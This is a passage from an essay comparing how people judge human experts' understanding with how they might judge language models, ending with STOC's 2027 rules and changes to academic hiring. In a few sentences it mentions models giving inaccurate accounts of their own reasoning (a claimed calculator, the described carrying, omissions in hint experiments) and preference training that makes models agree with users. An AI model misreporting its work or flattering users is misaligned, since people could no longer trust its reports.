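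An idea's source may also be private, which makes it even harder to trace. Suppose a company's AI agents search DNA databases and find an unknown enzyme system. A university team then objects that it had already found the same enzymes and discussed them with the company's chatbot before publishing anything.

The company may have trained its model on that conversation, or an employee who had heard of the team's work may have guided the search. The agents may also have found the same thing independently in the same databases, as competing research groups often do. The enzymes would be equally real in each case, so to choose between these explanations, outsiders would need the instructions people gave the agents, records of what the agents searched, and evidence of what was in the training data.

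Whether someone has an idea is a separate question from where it came from. Millions of people who learned about natural selection from others have the idea, because they can apply it to new cases and say what would count against it. A model that got a discovery from somebody else could have the idea in the same way, and one that found it independently might not. Building on the unit distance proof, Bloom and three other mathematicians have already used related techniques to disprove a version of another conjecture by Erdős. This shows that the proof contains an idea that can be used elsewhere, but in that case it was people who used it.

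## How people judge a human expert's understanding

Bloom and his colleagues showed that they understood the unit distance proof by using its techniques on another conjecture. People always judge each other's understanding from outside, without examining anyone's brain. How they do this, and how often they are wrong, matters for language models because it would be unfair to demand more evidence from a model than from a physicist unless the two differ in some relevant way.

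### Five kinds of evidence for a layperson

Judging an expert is hardest for someone who doesn't know the subject, especially when two experts disagree. The philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a layperson can still have good reasons to think one expert has better reasons than the other. Similarly, a juror who did not see a crime can find out which witness was at the scene and which has poor eyesight.

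Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large store of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply it to new questions. He lists five kinds of evidence that could help a layperson choose between experts:

- the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of their expertise, including degrees and other credentials
- their interests and biases
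- their track records

When two experts disagree, a layperson often can't tell whether their premises are true, but can notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as modest evidence of expertise. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce those without knowing more. Smooth replies from a language model are even weaker evidence. Collins (2024) remarks in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that models like ChatGPT give fabrications as fluently as facts. Answering every objection is also weak evidence of expertise in a model, since it can write a plausible reply to almost anything, including a correct objection.

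Agreement from other experts helps only if they are at least partly independent of each other. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. The strength of this evidence for H is

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)]

If Y believes whatever X believes, as a guru's follower does, the second fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. Suppose each expert accepts H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. If H starts with a 50% chance of being true, one expert's support raises this to 80%. Support from a second, independent expert raises it to about 94%, but support from a follower of the first expert leaves it at 80%.

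Five chatbots that agree may therefore be little better than one, because they learned from much the same text. Asking one model repeatedly helps when its errors vary by chance, but not when it makes the same mistake every time. However, Goldman treats people as partly independent if they agree with an expert only after considering objections that the expert had missed. The referee agents that checked the August proof about the zeta function did something similar. Two of them found a false assumption in the proof, even though they were all copies of the model that wrote it.

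Credentials certify that someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. Language models also pass many professional exams, but examiners designed those exams around the mistakes people make, so a model's pass may not show the same mastery.

To show how much interests can matter, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. The company that sells a language model also has a financial interest, and training on people's preferences can make a model agree with its user. If every company trains its models this way, comparing the models' answers won't reveal the bias. Goldman raises the same difficulty about biases that a whole discipline shares.

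Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. People who aren't experts can check some of an expert's claims later, even if they couldn't when the claims were made. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether there is one. Language models have a strong record of this kind in programming, where a user can see whether the code works. In mathematics their successes are also easy to verify, but as Wood pointed out about AI proofs, the public doesn't see the failures.

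A layperson can also lose a reason to trust a speaker by learning more about them. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Users are in much the same position when they learn that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it was using a calculator but didn't have one.

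### The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly reported an experiment on how far good delivery can make up for a lack of content. They introduced an actor as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an expert on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him lecture on game theory in the education of doctors. They had coached him to use double talk, invented words and contradictions, mixed with jokes, and to answer questions in the same way. One group heard the lecture in person and two others watched a recording. The 55 listeners, who included psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, gave mostly favourable ratings. One claimed to have read Dr. Fox's publications, and none detected the hoax.

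The listeners had advanced training, but not in game theory, and the questionnaire asked more about the lecture than about whether the lecturer understood the subject. In 2014 Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original recording to several groups of students, who also rated it highly but, when asked directly, did not believe they had learned much. People can therefore enjoy a fluent explanation without being fooled by it, and asking them directly may be enough to find out whether they were.

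Presentation can also make good work look bad. Aaronson reports that when Moshkovitz read the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Lean had certified, it seemed to her like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". She complained that it cited irrelevant papers and relied on earlier results without discussing why they could be used despite known impossibility results. In a person's paper, these would be signs that the author didn't understand the subject well enough.

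### Talking like an expert and contributing like one

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, fooled a more demanding audience without talking nonsense. He first interviewed physicists who study gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time, in 1972. From the mid-1990s, he spent about ten years going to nearly all their conferences and talking physics with them over meals. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test in which a physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which was which, and two chose Collins as the real physicist. The news report *Faking it for physicists* (2006) gives the same figures.

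Collins could not do the calculations, contribute to the papers or help to build the detectors. He calls what he had interactional expertise, which Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes as fluency in the language of a specialism without fluency in its practice. People who can also do the work have contributory expertise. Collins thinks interactional expertise is enough to make sensible technical judgements, and he doesn't regard it as bluffing. He notes that managers of technical projects and scientists who review each other's papers are often in a similar position.

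In 2015 Collins repeated the test with eight new questions and more people. Markers gave each answer between 1 point ("does not know") and 4 points ("knows"), so the maximum was 32. The average scores depended heavily on who was marking:

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
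| Three other physicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |

The specialists' marks clearly separated the specialists and Collins from everyone else, while the social scientists gave all four groups much the same marks. Collins concludes that the public is easy to fool because all experts look alike to it. So few people did the marking that this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with Goldman's worry about smooth replies. It also means that a language model's ability to impress ordinary users is weak evidence that it understands physics.

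By then Collins had been away from the field for several years, and one of his answers was out of date. Asked why engineers might build a detector underground, he wrote about wind changing the density of the air, a leading explanation around 2000. Physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the earth's surface mattered more. Collins did not know this and at first thought the physicists' answers were wrong. A language model can make the same kind of mistake about anything that changed after its training, unless it looks up newer sources.

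Collins's distinction came out of an argument about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had claimed that computers would never have human-like intelligence without bodies to experience the world as people do. The AI researcher Doug Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman with severe disabilities from birth who had become entirely fluent through conversation. Dreyfus's defenders answered that she still had a body, with a front and a back. Collins's own case partly supports Lenat, because he learned so much from talk alone. But he talked with physicists rather than only reading their work, and he already knew what a mirror and a gust of wind were, which Bender and Koller's octopus did not.

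A chatbot that only answers questions would have interactional expertise at most. The agents that raised the bound on the zeros of the zeta function made a contribution by Collins's standard, because they calculated, tested and proved something that mathematicians had wanted to know. The same model might not be able to contribute to gravitational-wave physics, just as physicists from elsewhere in the department did poorly on Collins's test.

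*Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) argues, in the same sociological tradition, that the intelligence is in the people and not in the models. It reports that people and models responded very differently to a newly invented version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about choosing between three doors. It predicts that models will soon match people on the new version, through mechanisms that don't require the models to be intelligent. This could be true, but then the puzzle can't decide the question, because the models' later success would not count against the argument.

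### Questions that show what someone has understood

Teachers and psychologists have found better ways to test understanding than listening to a polished explanation. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight advanced physics students and eight undergraduates to group 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates, who had taken one semester of mechanics, tended to group the problems by the objects in them, such as springs or slopes. The advanced students grouped them by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy, so they could put a spring problem with a slope problem.

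In this kind of test, people have to see that two problems which look different are alike. They don't have to solve the problems or define anything, so a memorised formula is of little use. A language model can sort problems too, but it may have read that experts sort by principle, or have seen the same problems with their solutions. To test a model, researchers would need new problems whose surface details suggest the wrong group. Chi and colleagues used problems like this in a second experiment, pairing the same objects with different principles.

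Concept tests identify students who can calculate but not explain. The best-known is the Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. It contains no calculations. In one question, a heavy truck hits a small car, and students choose which exerts the greater force on the other. The forces are equal by Newton's third law, but many students who can state the law choose the truck.

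In 1998 the physicist Richard Hake compared the results of such tests from 62 introductory courses. He measured how much of the possible improvement each class had achieved:

gain = (score after the course − score before) / (100% − score before)

The average gain was 0.23 in 14 traditional courses with 2,084 students. With that gain, a class that starts at 40% finishes at about 54%. The average was 0.48 in 48 courses where students discussed their reasoning and got immediate feedback. Many students in traditional courses passed mechanics exams without giving up the ideas they arrived with.

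The wrong options in a concept test come from mistakes that students commonly make, so a version for language models would need options based on the mistakes that models make.

In an oral exam, the examiner can adapt the questions to the student. A student may have memorised the unit distance proof, so the examiner asks what would happen if the number field stayed the same while the number of primes grew. Someone who understands the proof will say that this gives Erdős's old result again, and explain why. If a student gets this wrong, the examiner can give a hint and see how much of the rest they work out alone. Written exams can include such questions, but the examiner has to guess in advance what a student won't understand.

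Anyone can question a language model in this way, and for longer than a student would tolerate. The examiner has to avoid sounding doubtful, because that can give away the answer, as the facial expressions of Clever Hans's questioners did. Human candidates also pick up such signals, and oral exams can favour people who are confident or have a familiar accent. Oral exams are most useful when the examiner knows the subject well, because otherwise the examiner, like Dr. Fox's audience, may not be able to tell whether a fluent answer is sound.

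### What people know about their own thinking

People can also be wrong about how they reached a conclusion. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in "Telling more than we can know". In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had affected their choice.

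Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an experiment from 1931 that resembles the hint experiments on language models. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie the cords together. When they were stuck, Maier walked past and set one cord swinging, as if by accident. Many soon tied a weight to one cord and swung it like a pendulum. But even when Maier pressed them, fewer than a third reported that his hint had helped.

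Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by drawing on common beliefs about its causes rather than by observing their own thinking. Their evidence was that people who had only read about an experiment gave much the same explanations as those who had taken part. Something similar seems to have happened when Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1.

People have some knowledge of their own reasoning. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people's reports are much better when they say what they are thinking during a task than when they explain it afterwards. The same may be true of models, since reasoning written before an answer can affect it and a later explanation cannot. But in hint experiments, the written reasoning has omissions too.

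Most people also overestimate how well they could explain things, a tendency that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday objects such as zips, locks and flush toilets, and then to write a full explanation of how some of these work. People rated their understanding lower after trying. The effect was weaker for facts, stories and procedures, such as how to cook a dish, perhaps because people find out more often whether they know those. Trying to explain something therefore helps people notice some of what they don't understand. By contrast, the models that Yuan and colleagues tested stayed confident in faulty reasoning they had just written out.

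People are also easier on their own arguments. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Hugo Mercier had people solve short logic problems and give an argument for each answer. Participants then assessed what they were told were other people's arguments about the same problems, but one of these was their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56% rejected their own argument in one experiment and 58% in another. They were more likely to reject it if it was wrong, so thinking it was someone else's made them better judges of it, not just more critical. Some language models similarly reject a false claim more often when it is attributed to someone else.

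People have these failings too, so finding them in a model doesn't show whether it has ideas. Two systems can fail in the same way for different reasons, and a model might give the explanations people usually give only because it learned from their writing.

### Where the comparison breaks down

People have similar brains, learn in similar ways, and can't memorize a library, so a few unfamiliar questions can be enough to test a student's understanding. We can't assume the same things about a model, so it needs a wider range of tests. These are easier to run in some ways, because researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times without it remembering earlier attempts, and can alter its internal activity to see what changes.

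A person also has a single, lasting track record, which physicists use to decide what is worth reading. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had lost his credibility over earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper that seemed to support those claims. Collins asked scientists in the field about it and found that only he had read it. To an outsider it looked like an important discovery, and in 2015 it still passed the automatic screening of a large online archive of physics papers. The physicists' judgement depended on years of experience with Weber that was not in the text.

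A language model's record is harder to use than a human expert's because a company may replace the model within months, and the new version may be better at mathematics but worse at admitting ignorance. The software around a model also affects its performance. A record for one version with one set of tools is good evidence about that combination, but we can't simply apply it to the next one the way we apply a scientist's record after a move to another university.

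Experts also answer for their errors. A careless surgeon or engineer can lose a licence, and a careless scientist can lose colleagues' trust, so laypeople can count on them having reasons to check their work. A company can suffer when its model is wrong, but the model has no career to protect. This matters more for whether we should trust a system than for whether it has ideas, because someone who publishes anonymously can understand a subject well while risking nothing by being wrong.

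Learning from correction is more closely connected with having ideas, since people should give up an idea when it fails. Once Collins learned why detectors might go underground, he could use that explanation from then on. A model that accepts a correction in one conversation normally starts the next without it, unless the software saves a note or the developers train it again. Within a long task, though, an agent can learn from a failure and apply the lesson many times. People with severe amnesia can follow an argument and change their minds, even though they forget it later. A lack of lasting memory therefore limits what a model can learn, but doesn't rule out its having ideas during a conversation or task.

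### When a paper no longer shows that its author understands it

Academics used to treat a difficult, correct paper as good evidence that its authors understood the subject, because it was hard to write one without understanding. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, no longer do. They say AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. People who do this might be unable to answer basic questions after a talk.

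The number of papers was also a concern. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 or more for 2027. STOC's public list shows 1,665.

The organisers therefore introduced new rules as an experiment. Under the STOC call for papers, nobody may author more than five submissions, all submissions are public, and reviewers can again see authors' names. Every author must be human and responsible for the work. Authors and reviewers may use language models, but must say how.

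Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. STOC requires the speaker to be visible and not AI-generated, though AI may help with the slides. Reviewers do not have to watch the video and mainly assess the paper, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era*, a post on their computational complexity blog, expect the video to show that at least one author understands the paper, and to discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts. They also worry that it will disadvantage authors who aren't native English speakers and worsen unconscious biases. The Dr. Fox lecture gives another reason for caution, since a recording shows delivery well and reviewers can't interrupt it to ask a question. But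 these reviewers are specialists, and in Collins's second test specialists were the ones who could tell the difference.

A good video would show that the author understands the proof, but not that the author found it. Someone could study an AI-generated proof for weeks, much as Collins studied the physicists, and then explain it well. This may be enough for a conference, because the audience wants to learn from the speaker. A university choosing a professor also wants to know whether the candidate will have good ideas later.

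*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes how hard it has become to judge an expert's understanding. Papers in the field list their authors alphabetically, so they don't show who did what. Candidates may word their statements about AI use carefully once committees start judging candidates by that use, and AI now seems to write many recommendation letters. Fortnow also asks whether universities will reward people for good prompting and access to expensive models.

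He recommends a proposal from a group of theory faculty. Hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones, and would test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly than before. They could do this in a "chalk talk", where the candidate explains the work at a board and answers questions, or in interviews with more mathematics.

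Huiberts points out in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that judging researchers by a few chosen papers is already common in Europe, including among German and Dutch research funders. This discourages people from publishing as many papers as possible, but three papers don't show who had the ideas any better than thirty do. Questions at the board are more useful for finding that out, because the committee can ask what the candidate tried before the method that worked and what they would try next.

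Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could also check how well candidates understand their research and what part they played in it. He suspects that computer science departments would be uneasy about letting an AI do this.
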